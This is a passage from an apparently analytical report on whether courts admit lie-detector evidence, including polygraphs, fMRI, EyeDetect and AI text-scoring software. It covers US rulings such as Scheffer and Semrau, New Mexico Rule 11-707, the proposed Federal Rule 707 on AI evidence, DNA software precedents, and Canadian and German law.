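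The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) gave two reasons that had majority support. First, scientists and courts disagreed so sharply about the polygraph's reliability that a complete ban was neither arbitrary nor disproportionate. Second, the ban did little damage to Scheffer's defence, because he could still give his own account and call witnesses to the facts, and lost only an expert's opinion that he was honest. The rules of evidence that the Court had struck down in earlier cases had excluded testimony about the events themselves.

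Only Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices Scalia and Souter joined Thomas in two further arguments. The four wrote that the ban protected the jury's role in judging credibility, because a polygraph's "aura of infallibility" could lead jurors to stop thinking for themselves. They also wanted to avoid long disputes over the examiner's questions and skill. Neither argument is part of the Court's holding, because only four of the nine justices supported them.

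Justice Kennedy, joined by three other justices, accepted the ban but doubted that it was wise. In the opinions that the American Polygraph Association (1998) reprinted in its journal, Kennedy wrote that the argument about the jury's role underestimated jurors. He noted that the Federal Rules had generally abandoned the old objection to experts giving opinions on the final question in a case. He also thought it inconsistent for the government to rely on polygraphs for vital security decisions but stress their inaccuracy in court. Thomas replied that using a polygraph to screen staff has less severe consequences than using one as evidence in a criminal trial.

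Justice Stevens, the lone dissenter, thought the ban violated both the Constitution and a federal statute. The statute requires the president to follow the federal courts' rules of evidence in military trials as far as practicable, and those rules contain no polygraph ban. Stevens pointed out that Rule 707 would require a court to exclude the polygraph result even if it were more reliable than the urine test. He also argued that the military had less reason than anyone to distrust its polygraphs, because it trained its examiners to strict standards.

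Counting Stevens, five of the nine justices rejected the argument about the jury's role. The decision depended on the dispute over reliability and on how little the ban hurt Scheffer's defence. Courts and legislatures may therefore ban polygraph evidence, but *Scheffer* doesn't require them to. A defendant with a newer test that scientists generally accepted would have a better argument against a ban, but would still have to show that excluding the test seriously harmed the defence.

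### Exclusion, agreement or discretion

American states have taken three main approaches to polygraph evidence. Knowles counted them in 2003:

| Approach | States |
|---|---|
| Exclude it for all purposes | 27, plus the District of Columbia |
| Admit it at trial if both sides agreed in advance | 17 |
| Admit it by agreement, but only for limited purposes | 2 (North Dakota and Ohio) |
| Admit it without agreement, but only after trial | 2 (Louisiana and Michigan) |
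| Leave it to the trial judge | 2 (South Carolina and New Mexico) |

A state can exclude polygraph evidence without finding it unreliable. In *State v. Porter* (1997), Connecticut's supreme court assumed that the polygraph could pass the Daubert test but still banned the evidence because it would prejudice a jury more than it would help. The court was also concerned about countermeasures, and cited an informal study in which a prisoner gave 27 other inmates 15 minutes of coaching before polygraph tests about breaking prison rules. All 27 privately admitted their guilt, but 24 passed. Raskin criticised the study, which also had no uncoached group for comparison, so it can't show how much the coaching helped.

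In states that admit results by agreement, the two sides usually have to agree before the test. Some of these states' courts argue that agreement makes a polygraph more accurate, because a suspect has more to fear when the result will count and the parties will choose a more impartial examiner. Most don't make this claim. A stronger argument is that agreeing in advance stops either side from hiding a bad result. But prosecutors can refuse to agree, and then a defendant who has already passed a private test can't use the result.

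Massachusetts, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Wisconsin all admitted polygraph evidence for years before banning it. Wisconsin's supreme court had allowed the evidence when both sides agreed to it, but concluded in 1981 that after seven years trial judges still had no adequate standards for deciding when to admit it.

### New Mexico's opposite policy

New Mexico has tried all three approaches. In 1961 its supreme court excluded a polygraph result that both sides had agreed to use. By 1974 it was allowing results by agreement, and in 1975 it began admitting them over the other side's objection. This caused problems, so in 1983 the court adopted Rule 11-707, which sets conditions for polygraph evidence. The court warned that if the rule didn't solve the problems, it would consider excluding polygraph testimony altogether.

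Rule 11-707 is a state rule that lets juries hear polygraph results, while Military Rule 707 bans them from courts-martial. (Federal rule-makers have separately proposed a Rule 707 on evidence produced by machines.)

In *Lee v. Martinez*, several defendants wanted to use polygraph tests they had passed, and prosecutors asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to repeal Rule 11-707. The court kept the rule, holding that the comparison question test is reliable enough to admit and that defendants don't have to prove this again in each case. A trial judge can still exclude a particular test under the state's version of Rule 403, but not because the judge distrusts polygraphs in general.

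Besides relying on the Daubert factors, Minzner argued that judges should resolve doubts about scientific evidence in favour of admitting it, and let the other side challenge it through cross-examination and its own experts. She also thought it unfair for officials to use polygraphs when deciding whom to arrest and prosecute, then object when a defendant offers a passed test as evidence. But a test can be accurate enough to justify further investigation and still not accurate enough to help decide a verdict, so the fairness argument is better as a criticism of how the government uses polygraphs than as evidence that they work.

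#### The argument over base rates

Prosecutors also argued that a test result means little unless the jury knows how many defendants are lying. In their example, 100 defendants, 90 of whom are lying, take a test that is right 90% of the time. Nine of the 10 truthful defendants pass, but so do nine of the 90 liars, so half of those who pass are lying.

Minzner replied that the test would still be informative, because passing it would raise a defendant's chance of being truthful from 10% to 50%. Her arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed 90% accuracy.

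The example also depends on each defendant taking only one test. A guilty person has a 10% chance of passing the 90% test each time. If the errors are independent, that person has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three tests, and a defence lawyer could try to present only a passing result.

Computer scoring programs could report, for example, a 93.3% likelihood that someone was truthful, but such figures assumed that half of the people tested were lying. Even if polygraphs became reliable enough to admit, Knowles would have barred the side offering the test from telling jurors any such percentage. The same caution applies to automated tools.

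#### What Rule 11-707 requires

Judge Jane Yohalem (2025), in *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens*, quotes the current conditions for admitting an examiner's opinion:

- A qualified examiner must have given the test. In 2004 this meant five years' experience or equivalent academic training, plus 20 hours of continuing education in the previous year.
- The examiner must have known about the person's background, health and education beforehand.
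- The test must have included at least two relevant questions and produced at least three charts.
- The examiner must have scored it numerically, using a method that polygraph experts generally accept as reliable.
- A recording must cover the whole examination, including the interviews before and after the test.
- At least 30 days before trial, unless the judge sets another deadline, the party offering the result must hand over any examiner's report, the charts, the recording and a list of any other polygraph tests that the person took in the case.

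The list of other tests helps prevent a defendant from hiding failed ones. The recording lets the other side's expert check how the examiner introduced the comparison questions, which can strongly affect the result. A court could usefully require similar safeguards for newer tools.

None of the conditions requires a minimum accuracy. The scoring requirement resembles the Frye test, but it depends only on whether polygraph experts accept the method, and they are the people most likely to accept it.

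Some evidence from New Mexico suggests that jurors do not blindly trust polygraph results. Honts testified at Knowles's hearing that juries in the state had convicted defendants even after hearing that the defendants had passed a polygraph test. This was one expert's recollection, and Minzner cited no study of whether polygraph evidence had made New Mexico's verdicts more accurate.

#### The 2021 and 2025 appeals

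Two later appeals show how much can depend on the rule's details. José Cabral was charged with sexually touching his eight-year-old niece. The police offered him a polygraph test but couldn't find an examiner who spoke Spanish, so he found one himself and passed. At his first trial, the judge excluded the result because his lawyer had disclosed the materials too late, and the jury couldn't agree on a verdict.

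At the second trial, the defence handed over the materials on time and told jurors in its opening statement that they would hear about the test. But on the fourth day the judge excluded the examiner's testimony because nobody had transcribed and translated the Spanish recording. Court interpreters said they would need more than 15 hours to prepare just the 15 minutes the prosecutor wanted to play. The jury convicted Cabral on both counts.

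In *State v. Cabral*, Judge Yohalem (2021) reversed the convictions and ordered a new trial. Rule 11-707 requires a copy of the recording, not a translation. There was no physical evidence or eyewitness, so the trial depended on whom the jury believed, and Yohalem found a reasonable probability that the examiner's testimony would have changed the outcome. The Supreme Court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Scheffer*, holding that excluding an expert's opinion on the defendant's honesty did not significantly damage the defence.

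The 2025 appeal concerned the questioning of a suspect after he failed a polygraph test. Jacoby Stevens, a suspect in the death of his one-year-old stepson, agreed to be tested by an FBI agent. The agent concluded that Stevens was lying when he blamed the boy's injuries on a fall from a rocking horse. In the questioning that followed, Stevens gave new accounts, saying he had dropped the child and had also shaken him after finding he wasn't breathing.

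The FBI had recorded the later questioning but not the test, and it refused to release copies of the charts. The trial judge therefore excluded Stevens's statements. Yohalem reversed this ruling, because Rule 11-707 applies only when someone offers the polygraph result itself at trial, and the prosecution wanted to use only what Stevens said after the test.

As a result, New Mexico regulates polygraphs much more strictly as evidence than as a way to obtain statements. Police can give an unrecorded test, tell the suspect that he failed, and use what he then says, even if the test itself would be inadmissible. Stevens received the examiner's report, but his own expert couldn't properly check its conclusion without the charts.

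### The brain scans in Semrau

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran companies providing psychiatric care in nursing homes, stood trial in Tennessee for defrauding government health programmes. The prosecution had to prove that he knew the bills were false. Semrau hired Cephos, the fMRI lie-detection company, to scan his brain while he answered questions about his billing.

Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, scanned Semrau separately about two billing practices. He concluded that Semrau was truthful about one and deceptive about the other. Laken blamed the second result on tiredness and repeated that scan on another day with shorter questions. This time he concluded that Semrau was truthful.

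The trial court refused to let Laken testify, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). The trial court had accepted that researchers could test the method and had published studies of it in peer-reviewed journals. But nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists did not generally accept the method for use in real cases. Semrau was also 63, older than the volunteers in the studies Laken relied on. Those volunteers had lied about minor matters because researchers told them to, whereas Semrau faced prison over events from years earlier.

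The court excluded the scan evidence under Rule 702 because the error rate was unknown and the experiments differed from real cases. It also excluded the evidence under Rule 403. Semrau had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so he risked nothing by failing. Jurors needed to know whether he was telling the truth about specific bills, but Laken could judge only his overall truthfulness, not whether any particular answer was true.

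If Laken had reported only the final results, Semrau would have appeared to pass on both topics. A court considering any automated tool should ask for every run, including any the operator discarded.

### EyeDetect in New Mexico and Utah

In 2018, a New Mexico judge let a jury hear the result of EyeDetect, an eye-tracking lie-detector test. John Rael, on trial in Taos for the alleged rape of a 14-year-old girl, had passed it. According to ABA Journal's *Law prof sees uphill climb for admission of EyeDetect lie-detecting technology*, five of the 12 jurors voted to acquit him, and the judge declared a mistrial. Rael later took a plea deal and avoided prison.

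Nobody can tell from one divided jury whether the test changed any votes. The ruling is also weak support for admitting EyeDetect in other cases, because a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, even in New Mexico. Rule 11-707 is of limited help because its requirements for an examiner and at least three charts are designed for polygraphs.

Two law professors quoted by ABA Journal disagreed about whether juries should hear such results. Laurie Levenson of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles said that people, not machines, should decide who is telling the truth, and worried that the test could clear guilty defendants. Clark Freshman of the University of California's law school in San Francisco replied that people can do worse than chance at spotting lies. He saw no reason to exclude a test from evidence if it is right even 70% or 80% of the time and generally free from bias. His argument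 depends on the test being that accurate for defendants, which laboratory studies by its developers don't establish.

Defendants in Utah have had less success. Lawyers for Jerrod Baum tried to use favourable EyeDetect and polygraph results at his trial for murdering two teenagers. The jury convicted him on all charges. Citing court filings, KSL's *Can a test detect those lyin' eyes?* reports that the New Mexico jury is the only one in the country to have considered an EyeDetect result.

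Christopher Browning, charged in Utah with raping a 72-year-old woman, scored 99 out of 100 on an EyeDetect test about one detail of her account, whether he had forced her to shower at knifepoint. An expert told the court that such tests are about 85% accurate. Prosecutors argued that eye-tracking is fundamentally no different from a polygraph, which Utah courts generally don't admit, and the judge excluded the result. KSL does not report the judge's reasons, so it is unclear whether the ruling rested on the test's accuracy or on the jury's role. Browning's lawyer asked the Utah Supreme Court to hear an appeal, and the request was pending when KSL reported on it.

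A juror could easily mistake Browning's score of 99 for a 99% chance that he was truthful. If the test is right 85% of the time about both liars and truthful people, a juror who was 90% sure that Browning was lying about the shower should still be about 61% sure after learning that he passed. The test also didn't ask whether he had raped her.

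## How United States courts test evidence produced by software

In *Semrau*, the head of the brain-scan company was ready to testify, so the judge could examine his methods under Rule 702. A lawyer could instead offer a program's output without any expert. For example, a paralegal could paste a witness's statement into a lie-detection program and tell the jury the score. Rule 702 governs the opinions of expert witnesses, but the paralegal isn't an expert and gives no opinion, so it is unclear whether the rule applies.

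### The gap and proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has studied this problem since 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial-recognition match that reaches the jury through someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. (Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.)

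Other rules give only partial protection. The hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Rule 902(13) lets a party certify that a record came from a particular machine, but an authentic record can still be wrong. Rule 901(b)(9) requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the judge needs to find only that a reasonable jury could believe that evidence. Rule 702 is stricter, because the judge must be persuaded that the method is more likely than not reliable.

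A program that copies the contents of a phone may not need an expert to explain it, but a second program that analyzes the messages and names the owner's key contacts does work that an analyst would otherwise do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, told the committee that a judge could currently admit the second program's conclusion through a lay witness without any Rule 702 review.

The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Such evidence would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee chose a separate rule partly because rule-makers had just amended Rule 702, in 2023.

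The committee's parent body voted in June 2025 to publish the draft for comment, and the draft came out that August. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publication, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The department's representative later told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert. A federal public defender replied that such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases.

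Rule 707 would have made little difference to the lie-detector cases so far, because the side offering the result usually had an examiner or scientist to explain it. It would matter more for software that analyzes text, which a lawyer or police officer can run in seconds without understanding how it works.

### The objections

The committee received 59 written comments by its February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

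Many commenters disliked the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Others thought the rule unnecessary, including the American Bar Association, which said the existing rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis (Lexvisio, 2026). They do if the judge applies them, but Roth's example shows that a judge could choose not to.

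The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026), by contrast, objected that the draft assumed parties would present this evidence without an expert, and so risked displacing Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. The draft was meant to stop parties from avoiding experts, but it might have encouraged them to try. NACDL also warned that states tend to copy the federal rules and could be left with one that is hard to change as the technology develops.

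In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness argued that judges shouldn't have to adapt "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to algorithms. The committee rejected separate standards for machines because a judge would then have to apply one set to an expert who relied on AI output and another to the output itself. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the committee's rule for much the same reason, since AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

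### What a judge would ask

The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 and accepted much of this criticism. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It drops the exemption for simple instruments, but does not cover facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps. It also requires the party offering the output to provide an expert, except in "exceptional circumstances" where other proof, such as convincing validation tests, shows that the output is reliable.

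A draft note that accompanies the rule lists what judges would usually consider:

- whether the training data represents the kind of people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
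- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why the system works

Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and producing validation studies with a low error rate. A party relying on most modern lie-detection models would need such testimony, since the makers can't say which features of a statement indicate a lie.

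A party can't cross-examine a program in front of the jury, as it can an expert. In its 2025 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules therefore tentatively backed a jury instruction on machine evidence, similar to the one judges may give about experts. The May version suggests telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

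Judges can already get similar advice from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies publish. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, has a chapter on AI by James Baker and Laurie Hobart. It gives judges questions about what the developers designed the system to do, whether the party is using it for that purpose, what data it learned from, and how accurate it is in conditions like those of the case. The question about purpose, for example, would count against a lie-detection program trained on hotel reviews. The manual isn't binding, but a lawyer could use it to challenge a lie-detection program without waiting for Rule 707.

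### A stalled proposal

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the revised rule for a second round of comments. It reported this to its parent body in June and put the rule on the agenda for a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers that autumn. The conference was to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the earliest any version could take effect was more than three years away.

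The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI. An OpenAI lawyer on the panel said she didn't believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for disputes about whether a recording is genuine. There is little sign yet that judges need it, since only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced such a challenge (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026).

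The Boston meeting appears to have ended without a decision to adopt or republish Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. For now, judges must apply the existing rules to AI evidence.

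### How DNA software passed the test

Courts have already admitted evidence from some complex software, including programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) used these programs as its example of machine-generated evidence.

A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people. The laboratory charts the DNA as peaks, which show the genetic variants present at about 20 places in the genome. One person has at most two variants at each place, so a clean sample from a single person is easy to read, but in a mixture of three people the peaks overlap. If there is very little DNA, some peaks may be missing and others may be noise. The software tries many combinations of genetic profiles and calculates how well each explains the chart. It then reports a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the chart if the suspect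 contributed DNA with its probability if an unrelated stranger did instead.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police had found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's housemate. Gissantaner's criminal record barred him from having a gun. The pistol carried DNA from three people, one of whom had supplied only 7% of it. A program called STRmix calculated that this DNA mixture was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was one of the three than if he was not. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling.

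Judge Jeffrey Sutton's opinion considered the Daubert factors in turn. Scientists had tested STRmix on mixtures they made in the laboratory, so they knew whose DNA was in each one. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed the program. In one study, it correctly excluded 99.1% of some 300,000 people whose DNA was not in the mixture, and most of the mistakes had low likelihood ratios, far below 49 million. Many forensic laboratories, including the FBI's, were using it.

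#### Small samples and secret code

The critics' best argument concerns poor samples. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that studies had established the method only within limits. For mixtures of three people, the person of interest had to have supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's alleged share was about 7%. STRmix's developers and users responded by pooling tests of 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. But in a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliably laboratories interpreted mixtures.

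Defendants have also asked to see the source code, and they have some reason to, since programmers found errors in STRmix that affected results in 60 Queensland cases. Courts have disagreed about whether defendants are entitled to see the code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code of TrueAllele, a rival program, so that the defence could challenge its reliability. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele although the defence had not seen the code. The defence could question the program's creator, who had testified.

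Developers argue that testing a program on known mixtures is a better check than reading its code. That is probably right for common errors, but the tests could miss a bug that appears only in unusual samples. For a lie detector based on a neural network, the code would be even less useful, because it would show how the network learns but not why it classified a particular statement as false. A defendant would learn more from the training data, the full test results and permission to run the program on new statements.

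#### Why lies are harder to make in a laboratory

A technician can mix DNA from three volunteers in the same proportions as the sample from Gissantaner's gun, dilute it to the same strength and repeat the test as often as needed. The technician knows whose DNA is in the tube, and the DNA behaves the same way whether or not anyone faces prison.

Researchers can't do the same with lies. They can tell a volunteer to invent a story, but they can't give that person a real motive to lie, such as protecting a brother or avoiding a conviction. Real witnesses have such motives, but researchers rarely know for certain which of them lied. The jail study of voice-stress software came closest to having both, because urine tests showed which men were lying about drugs. But it covered only one kind of short answer, and the men had much less to lose than a defendant at trial.

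People can also adapt to a lie detector, whereas they can't change their DNA to suit a test. A witness who learns that the software looks for vague wording can add details or ask a chatbot to rewrite the statement. A validation study of a text program could therefore go out of date even if the program never changed.

The two kinds of software also differ in the strength of their results. A likelihood ratio of 49 million, if it is right, can turn a remote possibility into near certainty. A text program with the 74.4% average accuracy has a ratio of about 3. The appeals court in *Gissantaner* could overlook a fair amount of doubt about the exact figure because the evidence would still be strong if the true ratio were a thousand times lower, but a lie detector's result may have no value if its ratio is three times too high.

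### A mock hearing

In a hypothetical case, a man is on trial in federal court for burning down his own warehouse. A former employee has given investigators a two-page written statement saying that he saw the owner there on the night of the fire. The defence wants to tell the jury that text-analysis software scored the statement 0.8 for "deceptive" on a scale from 0 to 1. The rulings below are predictions, and another judge might differ on some of them.

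The defence first offers the score through the paralegal who ran the program. Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that depend on scientific or technical knowledge. The defence could argue that the paralegal is only reporting a number, which is the gap in Rule 701 that Rule 707 addresses. A careful judge would probably refuse to admit the number unless someone could explain it. The defence then calls the vendor's chief scientist.

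The judge would want to know what a score of 0.8 means. The scientist might say that 80% of the test statements with this score were lies. If half of all the test statements were lies, the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. A juror who started with a 10% suspicion that the employee was lying should then raise it to about 31%, not 80%. But many programs produce scores that nobody has checked in this way, and a chatbot asked for a number between 0 and 1 will usually give one whether or not it means anything.

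**Rule 702(a)** requires expert testimony to help the jury. Federal courts generally don't let experts tell jurors whether a particular witness is truthful, because that is the jury's job. The defence could answer that people do little better than chance at spotting lies, but this jury will also hear cross-examination and other evidence. The score also covers the whole statement. If the employee lied about why he left the company but did see the owner, a high score would correctly indicate a lie but badly mislead the jury about whether he saw the owner. The judge would probably exclude the score at this step, though one who shared Justice Kennedy's confidence in jurors might let the defence continue.

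**Rule 702(b)** requires the testimony to be based on sufficient facts or data. The program had the complete statement, but if an investigator typed it up from an interview, the program partly scored the investigator's wording rather than the witness's. The judge would also ask about the training data. Invented hotel reviews and opinions about friends would not be enough for assessing a witness to a fire. The defence would probably lose on this requirement too, unless the vendor had trained the program on a good number of real witness statements and knew which were true.

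The defence's case is weakest on Rule 702(c), which requires testimony to be the product of reliable principles and methods. Researchers can test text software and have published hundreds of studies of it. But the prosecution would point out that few of those studies had verifiable ground truth, and that nobody knows the error rate for witnesses in criminal cases. No accepted standard sets the cutoff score, and scientists haven't generally accepted the method for use in court. A New Mexico judge following *Lee v. Martinez* might leave some of these doubts to the jury, but a federal judge applying the 2023 amendment would probably exclude the score.

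**Rule 702(d) requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to this case.** The defence has more control over this requirement than the others. It should be able to produce the exact text it entered, the program version, the settings and the result of every run. If a second run gives 0.55, the judge has good reason to exclude the first result. The judge should also ask which other programs the defence tried. Suppose five programs each flag 25% of truthful statements. If their errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one will flag a truthful witness's statement. With complete records and a stable result, the defence would probably satisfy this requirement, but it must also satisfy the other three.

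**Rule 403** lets a judge exclude evidence if its dangers substantially outweigh its value. Even if the score survived Rule 702, experts might have to argue for a day about training data and base rates to stop jurors from reading 0.8 as an 80% chance of lying. The score multiplies the odds of lying by 4 at best, so the judge would probably exclude it. *Scheffer* suggests that excluding it wouldn't violate the owner's right to present a defence, since his lawyers can still cross-examine the employee and call their own witnesses to the night of the fire.

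The defence could make better use of the software before trial. If the software finds that the employee gave two different times for seeing the owner, a lawyer can ask him about them in front of the jury. The contradiction is then the evidence, so nobody needs to prove that the software is accurate.

### No ruling yet on an AI credibility score

No American court appears to have ruled, in a reported decision, on whether a jury may hear an AI score for the truthfulness of a written statement. *Semrau* is probably the closest federal appeals ruling, because it also concerned a new technique with an unknown error rate in real cases. Courts in New Mexico and Utah have ruled differently on EyeDetect, and neither ruling binds a federal court.

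A score could still affect a case without passing any of these tests. Under Rule 1101, the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply when a judge issues a search warrant, decides on bail or sentences a defendant. A police officer could cite an AI score when asking for a warrant, usually without the suspect there to object, and the judge would have no duty to hold a Rule 702 hearing first.

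## How other countries treat lie-detector results

Courts outside the United States also tend to exclude lie-detector results, but often for reasons that have little to do with error rates. Greater accuracy could resolve some of the courts' objections, but others would apply even to a machine that made no errors.

### Canada's rules against supporting your own witness

In *R. v. Béland* (1987), an accomplice had directly implicated the defendants in a conspiracy to commit robbery. After the evidence had closed, they asked the judge to reopen the case so that they could take polygraph tests and use the results. The trial judge refused, an appeal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the trial judge. The Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Polygraph tests* explains the four rules of evidence behind the decision:

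- A party may not present evidence just to make its own witness more believable, which lawyers call "oath-helping".
- Telling the same story earlier to someone else doesn't make a witness more credible, and a polygraph test is an earlier telling.
- Defendants may offer evidence of their general reputation but not of particular good deeds, such as being honest during a test.
- An expert may give an opinion only on a subject that judges and jurors can't understand without help, and judging honesty is their ordinary work.

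Justice William McIntyre's practical objection to polygraph evidence was that it would cause delays and complications without making verdicts any more certain. He wrote that the ruling did not depend on fear of the polygraph's inaccuracies, which the court had too little evidence to assess. He thought that even a significant error rate would not be enough by itself to exclude the results. India's chief justice, Balakrishnan, quoted the opinion at length in a 2010 judgment, *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*.

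He also quoted the legal scholar D.W. Elliott, who doubted that an advance agreement between the two sides stops defendants from hiding failed tests, because a defence lawyer can arrange secret practice tests before approaching the prosecution. This is a good argument against relying on such agreements, as some American states do, unless the defence must also disclose every earlier test.

The same rules would apply to a new tool, however accurate it was. The rule against oath-helping would not apply to a score used to discredit the other side's witness, but the rule on experts would. That rule is based on the assumption that judges and jurors can assess honesty without help. Experiments in which people judge strangers' statements give little support for this assumption, although judges and jurors at a trial also have cross-examination and other evidence. Canada has a separate admissibility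 test for novel science, which the Supreme Court of Canada considered in *R. c. Trochym* (2007) for testimony that a witness gave after hypnosis.

Canadian family courts have been less consistent. In 1995 a British Columbia judge let a parent support his denial of sexual abuse with a polygraph test he had passed, and weighed the result with the other evidence. More recent family cases in the province have followed *Béland*.

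Canadian police can still use the polygraph to obtain statements. Courthouse Libraries BC's *Admissibility of statements or confessions made before or after polygraph tests* explains that judges may admit what a suspect says before or after a test, but generally not if police used the test coercively. A jury can therefore hear a confession made after a failed test, but not the test result.

### Germany's change of reasons

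Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) banned the polygraph from criminal cases in 1954, even for defendants who wanted to take it. It held that recording involuntary reactions violated a person's dignity and freedom of will. Austria's Supreme Court adopted this view in OGH (1977), which bars the polygraph at trial and in preliminary investigations, even if the accused agrees.

In BGH (1998), Germany's Federal Court of Justice abandoned its view that a polygraph test violates the dignity of a person who consents to it. A man convicted of sexually abusing a child had asked for a test, and the trial court had refused, saying it would make him a mere object of the proceedings. The BGH answered that dignity includes the freedom to decide one's own fate, so the state shouldn't invoke dignity to deny a defendant a test that he hopes will clear him. It also reasoned that a polygraph gives no view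 into the soul, since no bodily reaction is specific to lying, and that judges may already take note of a defendant's blushing or sweating.

The man still lost, because the court declared the comparison question test "completely unsuitable" evidence, a category that lets German judges refuse a request to hear it. The court had commissioned expert reports, and gave these reasons:

- Nobody can reliably choose suitable comparison questions without already knowing whether the person is guilty.
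- Studies reporting 70% to 90% accuracy relied either on mock crimes or on real cases that confessions had confirmed, and the test result can influence who confesses. In one set of 402 Canadian police cases, researchers had a usable check on the result in only 89.
- Judges would have to accept the examiner's conclusion without being able to follow or verify it, although German law makes them responsible for the verdict.

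The court said the test could have some value as evidence if a broad enough body of data showed that certain reactions are closely connected with lying, "for whatever reason". A vendor would therefore need much better field data, but not a complete theory of lying.

The court also argued, less convincingly, that accuracy within a group gives no information about whether a particular person's result is correct. Taken literally, this argument would exclude almost all statistical evidence, including DNA. If the person resembles the group, group data can show how much the result should change a judge's estimate, even though they can't establish that the result is correct.

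The court was slightly less critical of the concealed information test. It called the test unsuitable once the accused has learned the details of the case, which has always happened by the time of trial. This leaves open its use early in an investigation.

#### Later rulings and dissenting courts

The BGH has since hardened its position. According to the case note *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*, the court held in 2010 that its basic objections to the comparison question test would stand even if the results had slight value as evidence. A modest improvement in accuracy would therefore probably not change the court's position. In BGH (2018), it dismissed a complaint about a polygraph examination in a single sentence.

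Some lower courts disagree, especially in family cases. Before the 1998 ruling, a court in Bamberg considered a parent's test result in a dispute over contact with a child, and one in Oldenburg relied on a report giving a 95% probability that the suspicion against a father was unfounded, a figure that depends on the assumed base rate. The higher regional court in Dresden accepted in 2013 that a polygraph could help clear an innocent parent, and in 2017 a criminal court in Bautzen treated a passed test as evidence in a defendant's favour.

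### Could software meet Germany's standards for human experts?

German courts do hear from psychologists who assess whether a witness's statement is credible, most often in sexual abuse cases. BGH (1999) set minimum standards for this work. A 14-year-old girl had accused her adoptive father of abusing her over eight years, and a psychologist had found her account credible. The defence listed specific faults in the psychologist's report and asked for a second expert. The trial court refused because it considered the first expert careful and experienced. The BGH overturned the conviction.

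An expert must now work roughly as follows:

1. Assume at first that the statement is untrue.
2. List the realistic ways in which an untrue statement could have arisen in this case, such as a deliberate lie, suggestion by an adult, or memory gaps that the witness filled in.
3. Choose methods that can test each explanation. These usually include analyzing the content, comparing the witness's accounts over time, tracing how the accusation arose, and assessing whether the witness could have invented it.
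4. Treat the statement as based on real experience only if the facts no longer fit the assumption that it is untrue.

The expert assumes that the statement is untrue in order to test it, and this assumption is not an estimate of how many witnesses lie. If the expert can't reject it, the statement is unconfirmed but not necessarily false. The standards are still influential, and *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, a report published by Germany's federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM), calls the ruling the foundation of the case law to this day. However, *Epistemological Misunderstandings of the German Federal Court of Justice in Criminal Cases* (2024) argues that the court misunderstood how the null hypothesis, the scientific term for such a starting assumption, should work.

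The content analysis relies on signs such as unusual details, spontaneous corrections and admitted memory gaps. The court accepted that each sign is only slightly better than chance but reasoned that together they are much stronger, which is true if their errors are independent. Ten independent signs that each multiply the odds by 1.2 would together multiply them by about 6. But a witness may show several of these signs just because they are talkative, and then the signs together add much less.

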